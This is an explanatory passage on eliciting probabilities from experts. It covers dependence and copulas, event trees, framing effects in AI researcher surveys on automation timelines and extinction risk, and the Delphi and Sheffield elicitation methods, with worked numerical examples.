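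Fitting a distribution to four-step answers is harder, because the standard instructions do not define the best guess. One expert may report the most likely value and another the median, and these can be far apart in a lopsided distribution. Hemming and colleagues say the basic protocol was not designed to produce a full distribution, and nobody has yet done the testing needed to standardise the fitting. They advise analysts who fit one anyway to document their assumptions and explain them to the experts.

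### Why the links matter

The output of a model with several uncertain inputs also depends on whether those inputs tend to be high or low together. Suppose event A has a probability of 0.3 and event B a probability of 0.2. If they are independent, meaning that learning whether one happened would not change the probability of the other, the probability of both is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If B instead has a probability of 0.5 when A happens, the probability of both is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, two and a half times as high, although the individual probabilities have not changed.

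The 0.5 is a conditional probability, the chance that B happens if A does. B has an overall probability of 0.2 and a 0.15 probability of happening together with A, so the probability that B happens without A is 0.05. If A does not happen, the probability of B is therefore about 0.07. An analyst can read this number back to the expert. If the expert thinks B is quite likely even without A, one of the earlier answers must be wrong.

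Links have a larger effect when a model multiplies many quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose each of four such factors has a lognormal distribution whose 95% quantile is three times its median. If the factors are independent, the 95% quantile of their product is nine times its median, because a high value of one factor usually coincides with moderate values of the others. If they always rise and fall together, it is 81 times the median. Even if an expert panel estimated each factor's distribution perfectly, an analyst who misjudged how the factors are linked could be wrong about the 95% quantile of annual damage by a factor of nine.

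In practice, analysts multiply the factors using a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each factor from its fitted distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to build up a distribution of the result. If it draws each factor separately, it treats the factors as independent, even if no expert said they were.

### The median question and the Gaussian copula

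A single conditional probability can't fully describe the link between two quantities that can each take many values, and asking about every combination would exhaust the expert. One shortcut is to ask about the medians. Suppose an expert has given distributions for a valley's heaviest rainfall and its flood damage next year. The analyst then asks how likely the damage is to be above its median if the rainfall is above its median. An expert who sees no connection should answer 0.5. An answer near 1 means the expert expects the two to be almost always high together or low together, and an answer below 0.5 means the expert expects one to tend to be high when the other is low.

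The analyst can then use a copula, a formula that joins separate distributions into a joint one without altering them. The Gaussian copula uses the dependence between two normal variables with correlation ρ. A simulation draws two correlated normal values and converts each into its percentile, so that a value exceeding 90% of the normal distribution becomes 0.9. It then finds the values at those percentiles in the expert's distributions for rainfall and damage. After thousands of repetitions, each quantity has the distribution the expert gave it, and high rainfall tends to come with high damage.

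The answer to the median question gives ρ. For two normal quantities with correlation ρ, the probability that one is above its median given that the other is above its median is p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2)). An answer of 0.75 therefore implies a correlation of sin(π/4), or about 0.71. The result is sensitive to the answer, since 0.7 gives a correlation of 0.59 and 0.8 gives 0.81.

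If rainfall and damage were independent, the chance that both exceed their 95% quantiles would be 0.25%. With the copula and a correlation of 0.71, it is about 2%.

But the answer of 0.75 describes only the middle of the two distributions, and the rest of the relationship comes from the assumed copula. Under the Gaussian copula, the link weakens towards the extremes. If rainfall exceeds its 95% quantile, damage has about a 40% chance of exceeding its own 95% quantile, but at the 99.9% quantile the chance is only about 17%. Another expert might believe that damage falls at the same percentile as rainfall in half of all years and is unrelated to it in the other half. That expert would also answer 0.75 to the median question, but the chance of damage exceeding its 99.9% quantile when rainfall does would be about 50%, roughly three times the copula's figure. When the extremes matter most, the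 analyst should ask about them directly, for example by asking how likely damage is to exceed its 95% quantile if rainfall does.

### How well experts judge dependence

Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, reviewed the literature and found extensive guidance on eliciting one uncertain quantity but very little on eliciting several dependent ones. Choosing how to ask about dependence involves a compromise, because the question that best fits the model may be the hardest for the expert to answer.

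In *Assessing Dependence*, one of the main experimental comparisons, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six kinds of question in two experiments. They found that asking people directly for a correlation was the most accurate method and the easiest for participants. Averaging several people's answers improved accuracy further. The median question avoids having to explain what a correlation is, but on this evidence an analyst whose experts already understand correlations has little reason to prefer it.

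The number of questions also grows quickly, since ten quantities form 45 pairs. Answers that look reasonable one at a time can be impossible together. If X rises closely with Y, and Y rises closely with Z, then X cannot usually fall when Z rises. Analysts usually reduce the burden by asking experts which links matter, eliciting numbers only for those, and treating the other pairs as independent. They can also look for a common cause. If rainfall drives both flood damage and crop losses, experts can estimate each loss for a wet year and a dry year, and may not need to consider how the two are correlated.

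### Event trees and conditional trees

An event tree breaks a complicated outcome into a sequence of events that experts can judge one at a time. It starts with an initiating event and branches at each later point where things could go differently. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of an extreme flood in a given year. The experts judge that the gates have a 10% chance of jamming in such a flood, and that if they jam, there is a 20% chance that the crew can't reach them in time to open them by hand. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure gives the total risk of failure from extreme floods.

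In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute adapted this idea to identify the near-term events most informative about a distant risk. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who proposed events that would substantially change their views about the danger from AI. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, depending on the answer to each question.

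A question is more informative the further its answer would move a forecaster's estimate on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2%, and some event has a 25% chance of happening by 2030. If the event would raise her estimate to 5%, its absence must lower the estimate to 1%, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. On average, learning the answer would move her estimate by 1.5 percentage points. If the event would raise the estimate only to 2.3%, the average movement would be 0.15 points. A question about an alarming but very unlikely event may be even less informative. If the event has a 0.1% chance and would raise her estimate to 50%, the average movement is about 0.1 points.

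The institute compared the questions from its interviews with the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. This suggests that popular questions are often poor guides to the long-term risk, and that interviewing experts is a good way to find better ones. But only eight people supplied the conditional forecasts, and "informative" here refers to how much an answer would change their minds, not whether it would bring them closer to the truth.

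### Where chains of judgments go wrong

The most damaging mistake is to answer a conditional question as if the earlier events had not happened. On an ordinary day, the dam's gates might have a 2% chance of jamming and the crew a 1% chance of failing to reach them. If experts gave those numbers, the estimate for the whole chain would be 1 in 500,000, a hundred times too low, because the storm that fills the reservoir also washes debris into the gates and floods the road.

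Earlier successes can change the odds in the same way. Suppose an attack on a computer network has five steps, and a typical attacker has a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives about a 3% chance that the attack succeeds. But an attacker who has completed the first step is probably better than typical. If their chance at each later step is 80%, the attack has about a 20% chance of success. A similar error can make a system look too safe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that attempts to put numbers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often assume that the arguments are independent. Three arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being wrong if they are independent, but a 1 in 10 chance if each is wrong only when the same test is faulty.

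Small errors in the same direction also build up. If an expert overstates each of five probabilities by a fifth, their product is about two and a half times what it should be. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, but a habit such as avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1 affects every step.

Trees can also leave out routes to the outcome. A chain gives the probability of reaching the outcome by one route, which a reader can easily mistake for the probability of the outcome itself. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with some major causes removed. Participants should have moved all the missing probability to the branch for other problems, but they moved far too little, and professional mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing. Listing many ways for something to happen can also push the total too high,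 because people tend to give every listed branch some probability. An analyst can ask for the overall probability as well and have the expert explain any difference between it and the tree's total.

Conditional probabilities are also easy to misread as causal effects. A forecaster might think a catastrophe is more likely if governments sign an emergency treaty on AI, because they would sign one only after something alarming had happened. She could still believe that the treaty would reduce the danger. An analyst who wants to know what the treaty would achieve has to ask what would happen with and without it in otherwise identical circumstances.

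When combining several experts' chains, the analyst should multiply the probabilities along each expert's chain before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert gives 0.9 for both steps of a chain and another gives 0.1 for both. The first expert puts the whole chain at 0.81 and the second at 0.01, so weighting their beliefs equally gives 0.41. Averaging the answers at each step before multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This result is lower because it ignores the fact that the same expert gave both high answers.

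## How wording and scale change the answers

A researcher who sees a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060 should give consistent answers whether asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50% or for the probability by 2060. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI tests this by randomly assigning respondents different versions of the same question. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey since 2016 among people who publish in leading AI venues. The newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and reports answers from December 2024.

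### The date of human-level AI

Some respondents receive fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others receive fixed years, none more than 50 years away, and estimate the probability that the event will have happened by then. Respondents are assigned to a version at random, so the two groups should give roughly the same forecasts. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a paper on the 2023 edition, that fixed years tend to produce later forecasts.

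The fixed-years version also leaves more to the analyst's judgement. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves to find the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. Suppose a respondent's last answer is a 20% chance within 50 years. That person's 50% date is 155 years away if the chance in any one year never changes, or 88 years away if it grows in proportion to the time elapsed, and nothing the respondent said favours either date.

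The description of the event makes a much larger difference. In one version, respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, respondents estimate when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone employs them. In every edition, respondents have put the second event decades after the first, even though it can't come later, because occupations consist of tasks.

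The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2022 and 2023 figures from Grace and colleagues, and the newest from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey taken | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
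| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the dates respondents gave for the automation of every task and of every occupation has nearly halved since 2022, but mainly because both dates have moved closer to the present. Respondents put the automation of every occupation 3.7 times as far away as the automation of every task in 2022, and 4.1 times as far away in 2024.

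According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the new edition don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording contribute. The two versions differ in more than one word. Respondents in the occupations group first estimate dates for several particular jobs and name a job they expect to be among the last to go, which may bring obstacles to mind. Only the tasks group is told to assume that science continues without major disruption, which should make its dates somewhat earlier. In *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer questions whether respondents really expect machines that outperform people at everything to sit unused for generations, and suspects that they haven't thought hard about it. Some respondents may also have been thinking of laws or customs that keep humans in certain jobs, although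 the question is about feasibility.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the gap as a framing effect, but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Machines would naturally reach that standard long before they could do every job better than anyone, so a reader can easily miss how strange the result is. The survey's own standard is far more demanding, and on that standard the answers contradict each other.

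One response is to treat the disagreement between versions as part of the uncertainty. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both versions of the 2023 question and recommends reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This reflects the uncertainty better than quoting 2047 alone. But the pooled range depends on how much weight each version gets, and no evidence shows which version better captures what researchers believe.

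### The probability of extinction

The 2016 edition had respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%. Later editions kept this question and added direct ones. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three:

- The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, from 1,321 answers.
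- The control version named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.
- The dated version repeated the general one but limited it to the next 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so answers to the control version should have been no higher than answers to any other version without a time limit. They were the highest, perhaps because the control version describes a scenario that respondents would otherwise have to think of themselves. The difference in medians exaggerates the effect, because people favour round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. The means differ by about a fifth.

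The same caution applies to changes over time, since a doubled median does not necessarily mean that concern doubled. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general version rose to 10% in the 2024 survey, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across all three versions combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if slightly fewer had done so.

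AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods argues that the finding of at least a 5% risk is robust, because every respondent answered both the five-outcome question and one of the direct ones, and all four questions produced similar results. This is good evidence that moderate changes in wording don't change the typical researcher's answer much. But all four questions asked for a percentage, so the results don't show how researchers would answer on another scale.

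### Percentages and odds

A survey of the public suggests that the scale can change answers far more than the wording does. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. The public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when a different form of the question asked for odds.

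The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, so it differed from the percentage version in two ways. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers disagreed about which mattered more. One argued that the scale alone could explain the difference, since 0.1% feels like a low risk and 1 in 1,000 like a high one. People mostly see percentages in ordinary settings such as election forecasts, and odds in talk of lotteries. Somebody who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may therefore pick a number that seems small on whichever scale the question uses. Another reader thought the examples mattered more and proposed swapping them, so that the percentage group would see rare events and the odds group common ones, such as a die landing on five. If the examples are responsible, the percentage group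 would then give the lower answers.

Neither of the public's answers deserves much trust. People may have said 5% out of a habit of using whole percentages, but a list of remote dangers may just as easily have influenced the answer of 1 in 15 million.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the tournament's own forecasters were probably less affected, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both points are reasonable, but neither is supported by a measurement. The critic answered that an effect of nearly six orders of magnitude could shrink greatly and still be enormous, and imagined a fall of three orders of magnitude for superforecasters and four for experts.

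In the tournament's published medians, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. If the critic's supposition is right, asking for odds instead of percentages would have given about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts. The two groups' best-known disagreement would have disappeared, and both would have considered the danger remote. There is no evidence that this would have happened, but the tournament didn't test it.

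### Partition dependence, unpacking and anchoring

Psychologists had documented several such effects long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. One is partition dependence, in which answers tend towards an equal split across the categories the question offers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

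Suppose an expert believes there is a 10% chance that a cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion of damage. Her answers give three quarters of the weight to her belief and one quarter to an equal split across the categories she is offered. If an analyst offers four categories and only one is above $1 billion, the equal split puts 25% there, and her answer is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 25%, or about 14%. If the analyst moves the boundaries so that three of the four are above $1 billion, the equal split puts 75% there, and her answers for those three add up to about 26%, almost double the first estimate.

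Answers to the five-outcome question in AI Impacts' survey could drift in the same way. An equal split would give extinction and other extremely bad outcomes 20%, so anyone who starts there and adjusts too little will overstate their probability. The ranges on a multiple-choice form may influence answers similarly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that gave the audience at a Harvard event a version of the general extinction question, with ranges to choose from. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The study lists the ranges as one possible reason why this was so far above the researchers' 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, so it is unknown how much of the difference was due to the ranges.

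Listing the branches of an event tree can raise the total probability people assign, a case of a general effect that psychologists call unpacking. In a 1994 experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave them an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so the list made the estimate more accurate by reminding people of causes they had overlooked. A list would make estimates less accurate for a risk that people already overestimate.

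Anchoring on their own best guess can make people's ranges too narrow, but people can also anchor on a number that someone else supplies. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

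An evidence dossier can also anchor forecasters. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Unlike the wheel's numbers, these estimates carried some information, so a forecaster could reasonably give them weight. But forecasters may treat them as independent even though the people who made them had read one another's work, and a client may later count the forecasters' own figure as further confirmation. Having experts write their first estimates privately doesn't prevent this if they have already read the dossier's numbers.

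### Which effects reach experts

Partition dependence affects specialists too. Fox and Clemen found that it weakened as people knew more about a subject, but it still appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities. This suggests that knowledge of the subject protects against it better than familiarity with the method. That is discouraging for questions about AI catastrophe, because even specialists have little evidence to draw on.

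Unpacking a category into specific diagnoses can raise the probability doctors give it. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a patient with abdominal pain and asked doctors how likely various diagnoses were. One group saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", to which they gave an average of 50%. Another group saw the same list with three more diagnoses added, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Both figures cover the same possibilities, because the first group's "none of the above" included the three added diagnoses.

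Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested anchoring by taking estate agents around a house in Arizona and giving them identical information apart from the asking price. Agents who saw a price of about $66,000 valued the house at about $68,000 on average, while those who saw about $84,000 valued it at about $75,000. An asking price is some evidence of value, so not all of the difference is error. Still, most agents did not count the asking price among their main considerations.

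AI researchers' answers have changed measurably depending on whether a question fixed years or probabilities, whether it asked about tasks or occupations, and whether it named loss of control as the cause of extinction. The effect of switching from percentages to odds has been measured only among the public, and that comparison also changed the examples. The institute's employee said in the same discussion that a project on forecasting low probabilities was under way.

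An analyst with a large expert panel can isolate the effect of the scale by randomly assigning half the experts to answer in percentages and half in odds, with the same examples for both. If answering in odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of a thousand, a few dozen people in each half would probably be enough to detect it. A panel of eight is too small for this test, but its facilitator can ask each expert for both a percentage and odds, point out that 5% is 1 in 20, and have the expert resolve any conflict before the analyst records a number.

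## The Delphi method

In the early 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously in rounds. RAND had already tried combining the published forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which it could check within a day.

In an early application of the method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. RAND kept the results secret for about a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* appeared in 1963. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.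 Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360. Nobody could check these answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether they had become more accurate or only more similar.

Delphi became popular after Helmer and Theodore Gordon used it in 1964 to forecast automation, space travel and other developments up to fifty years ahead. In 1969, Dalkey guessed in *The Delphi Method* that well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned.

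### The four working parts

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four defining features of the Delphi method: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. Each is meant to prevent a problem that arises in meetings.

Anonymity limits the influence of senior or talkative members. Dalkey notes that how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Repeated rounds let panellists change their minds, and anonymity lets them do so without losing face. Controlled feedback means the facilitator decides what panellists learn about one another's answers, usually the median and quartiles and sometimes written reasons. This removes discussion that serves the speakers' own interests. The facilitator takes the median or mean of the last round as the group's answer, so every member's estimate counts. Because the panel doesn't have to agree,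 there is less pressure to conform.

These protections are incomplete. A panellist who learns that most colleagues gave a very different number may feel pressure to move towards it, even without knowing who gave it.

In classical Delphi, the facilitator first asks panellists an open question about which issues matter and turns their replies into a questionnaire. The facilitator also asks panellists whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to explain why. Most researchers skip the open first round and write the questions themselves.

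### One estimate through three rounds

Suppose a county asks seven engineers how many years remain before it must replace a bridge deck. The table shows their answers.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 12 and 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 40 | 20 | 14 and 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 14 | 11 and 20 |

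After the first round, the facilitator sends everyone the median and quartiles and asks A and G, the two engineers outside the quartiles, for their reasons. In the second round, most of the engineers move towards 20. The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 52 years to 32, but the median stays the same because nobody has crossed it.

The facilitator then circulates the reasons. A has written that a nearby bridge of the same age and design already has badly corroded steel. G had assumed that the steel was stainless. The others didn't know about the nearby bridge, so they lower their estimates, and the median falls to 14 years.

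The engineers moved closer together in the second round, but the group's answer changed only in the third, because engineer A had information the others lacked. The county can't tell from the numbers whether that information was sound. If the nearby bridge had corroded because of a blocked drain, the same three rounds would have misled the panel.

### Variants

Real-time Delphi replaces separate rounds with a website that shows the group's answers and comments as they come in. Panellists can log in and revise their own answers at any time. This can save weeks, but the first people to answer may influence everyone who logs in later.

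Murray Turoff introduced Policy Delphi in 1970 to draw out the strongest opposing views on a policy. Panellists may rate each option for desirability and feasibility and give arguments for and against it. The method is useful for finding out why people disagree, but it isn't designed to produce a probability.

In a ranking Delphi, panellists propose items, such as the risks to a project, then shorten the list and put it in order. Analysts often measure agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every item has the same average rank. For m panellists, the average rank correlation between pairs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so a W of 0.5 among ten panellists gives an average correlation of 0.44. Panellists can agree on the order of the risks but disagree about their size. Two panellists may both rank fire first when one thinks it has a 1% chance and the other 30%.

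Wideband Delphi adds discussion to the method. The software engineer Barry Boehm developed it in the 1970s to estimate how much work a program would take. The estimators meet to discuss the task, fill in their forms privately, then discuss their differences and estimate again. The IDEA protocol is another version of Delphi that includes discussion. It is unclear whether discussion improves on written feedback. Rowe and Wright describe six comparisons of Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which panellists also talk between private estimates. The nominal group technique did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and there was no notable difference in the other three.

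Panels also vary greatly in size. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 people, although experiments with panels of three to 11 found no clear effect of size. Some studies use far more people, such as the Delphi study of AI risks, which had 272 experts. A few researchers have tried panels made up of language models.

### Stopping rules and consensus thresholds

Rowe and Wright advise facilitators to stop when the answers become stable, even if they are still far apart. Panellists may have good reasons to disagree, and further rounds would only press them to conform. Three rounds of structured questions are generally enough. In one experiment, accuracy improved until the fourth round, and in another it improved until the third and then declined. Panellists also tend to drop out after each round.

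Many Delphi studies, especially those used to write medical guidelines, aim for agreement instead. A study might declare consensus on a statement if at least 70% of panellists rate it 7 or higher on a nine-point scale. Other studies require 75% or 80%, and there is no statistical reason to prefer any of these thresholds over the others.

The choice of agreement threshold can determine whether a study reports consensus. Suppose 60% of the specialists in a field would endorse a statement. A random panel of 20 has a 25% chance of reaching 70% agreement but only a 5% chance of reaching 80%. A study that tested 40 such statements would on average report consensus on ten with the lower threshold and two with the higher one, although support in the field is 60% for all 40.

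Dropouts can also create consensus. If 12 of 20 panellists endorse a statement, agreement is 60%. If four of the eight dissenters leave before the next round, agreement rises to 75% without anyone changing their mind. Some studies also remove statements from the questionnaire once they pass and ask again about those that failed, so each further round gives failed statements another chance to pass but can't reverse an earlier pass.

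Analysts can limit these problems by setting the threshold and deciding how to treat dropouts before the first round, and by publishing the full range of answers from every round. Readers can then see how much of the agreement existed at the start.

### Evidence on accuracy

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other group methods. Delphi outperformed the average of individual judgments in 12 studies, did worse in two, and tied in two. It outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one, and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured procedures.

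The score of 12 to two makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rowe and Wright explain that only five of the 12 studies reported statistically significant improvements between rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not or by an amount that could have been due to chance. The last two found an advantage only under some conditions. In one, Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. The score also doesn't show how large the improvements were.

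Dalkey's 1968 RAND experiments suggest that the improvements are small. His participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. Dalkey also had two groups of five people answer 20 questions, each group alternating between discussion and questionnaires. The questionnaire answer was closer on 13 questions and the discussion answer on seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

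The gains between rounds may not come from the feedback. In some experiments, a control group answered the same questions again without learning what anyone else had said, and did at least as well as the Delphi group. Rowe and Wright suggest this is because most experimenters gave panellists only averages, so they could see that others disagreed but not why.

In 1996 Rowe and Wright tested this explanation by comparing three groups. One received averages, another received the panellists' reasons without averages, and the third received no feedback. Accuracy improved most in the group that received reasons. Its members were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. Members of the other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy.

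This is good evidence that reasons are more useful than averages. Rowe and Wright recommend giving panellists both, but their experiment didn't test that combination. The evidence on adding reasons to averages is mixed. A 1974 study by Best found some benefit, while Dalkey found none. Dalkey's students were guessing at almanac facts and perhaps had few good reasons to share, so his result may not apply to specialists.

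### Convergence without accuracy

RAND also published the best-known critique of Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Boehm, who developed wideband Delphi, instigated the review, which examined about 150 studies. Sackman concluded that the method was unreliable and urged governments and companies to stop using it until experiments had shown it to be sound. Helmer called the review a "singularly vituperative attack".

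Sackman's most important objection to Delphi was that it produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also complained of vague questions, snap answers to complex problems and experts whose opinions were often indistinguishable from those of laypeople, which are serious faults but could occur in any survey. He admitted that he had not proved that most Delphi results were wrong. The experiments that Rowe and Wright later reviewed give the method more support than he did, but they don't answer his objection about consensus.

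Dalkey's data support that objection. In the first round, questions with a wider spread of answers also had larger errors on average, so disagreement was a useful sign of error. After feedback, the spread shrank much more than the error, and a given spread now went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". If every panellist adopted the median, disagreement would vanish but the error would stay the same.

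The spread of the final answers is therefore an even poorer measure of uncertainty than the spread of answers in a poll. When Dalkey asked students for their quartiles and combined the resulting distributions, the combined distribution was on average three times as wide as the spread of their single best estimates.

Defenders of Delphi reply that convergence can make the group more accurate if the people who know most change their answers least. Suppose the true value is 100, and four panellists average 90 while the other six average 50, so the group average is 66. If the four keep their answers and the six move halfway towards the group average, the six now average 58 and the group average rises to 70.8, closer to the true value. But if the true value were 40, the same changes would make the group less accurate, because convergence moves the average towards the panellists who keep their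 answers, whether or not they are right.

Dalkey found that panellists who kept their answers tended to be more accurate in the first round than those who changed them. Among panellists equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. Both results support the defence. However, distance from the median affected movement much more than distance from the truth did, so an accurate panellist with an unusual answer was still under pressure to abandon it. When the first-round median was very accurate, later changes tended to make it worse.

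Differences in stubbornness also don't explain all of the improvement. If people had only moved towards the average, those who held firm and started out ahead of the group would have stayed ahead. Instead, the number of questions on which the whole group was more accurate than those who held firm rose from 94 to 125. Some of the people who changed their answers must have done more than copy the average, perhaps by recalling something relevant when they reconsidered.

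The defence also assumes that panellists can tell how much they know. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow in which panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate between rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. This suggests that expertise helps people decide when to keep their answers, although Rowe and Wright call the evidence slight. Self-rated expertise is a less dependable guide, since two studies found some relationship between it and accuracy, while four found none. A panellist who won't change an answer may be well informed or just stubborn, and the facilitator has a better chance of telling which if the panellist has to give reasons.

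## Facilitated discussion: the Sheffield framework and the IDEA protocol

In an open discussion, someone can correct a misunderstanding at once, whereas a Delphi panellist who misunderstands a question or a colleague's written reasons may never find out. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, had three specialists in motor neurone disease answer ten factual questions alone and then discuss them. On two questions, everyone's first answer was too high, but the group's answer was closer to the truth after the specialists reconsidered the time period in the question during the discussion.

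Discussion also lets experts share evidence. When the same group considered a new diagnostic test, one specialist pointed out that the disease takes various forms, and the others raised their estimates of how often the test would detect it.

Discussion also brings back the pressures that Delphi uses anonymity to avoid. Two allies may dominate the meeting, and a quiet member's evidence may go unheard. Groups can fall into groupthink, where members raise only ideas that everyone will accept and the group becomes overconfident in its answer. Some people stop defending an estimate because that would reveal it as theirs.

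The Sheffield framework and the IDEA protocol are both designed to get the benefits of discussion without these drawbacks. Both begin with private estimates and a facilitated discussion, but differ in what follows.

### A Sheffield workshop

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield framework at the University of Sheffield. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan advises facilitators to invite people who will listen to one another. An eminent expert who won't change their mind can instead submit a written judgment for the others to consider. He also advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another panel member.

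The client drafts the evidence dossier, and the experts add anything missing. During the workshop, the facilitator asks them to support their arguments with specific evidence from the dossier.

Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. To test this range, the facilitator asks the experts to imagine being told that the true value lies just outside it. Any expert who would believe this rather than suspect a mistake should widen the range. The experts then give their medians and either quartiles or tertiles, which divide the possible values into three equally likely parts.

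Software fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the facilitator shows the group all the curves. The discussion starts where the curves differ most. The facilitator draws out quiet members, restrains talkative ones and moves on when people begin to repeat themselves. O'Hagan reminds facilitators that an argument isn't twice as valid because two people make it.

The group then has to agree on a distribution. If the facilitator asked for a median again, the experts would probably bargain between the medians they had already given. O'Hagan therefore suggests picking three values and asking the group how likely the quantity is to exceed each one. He avoids values for which the group might answer 0.5, because that answer is easy to give without thinking.

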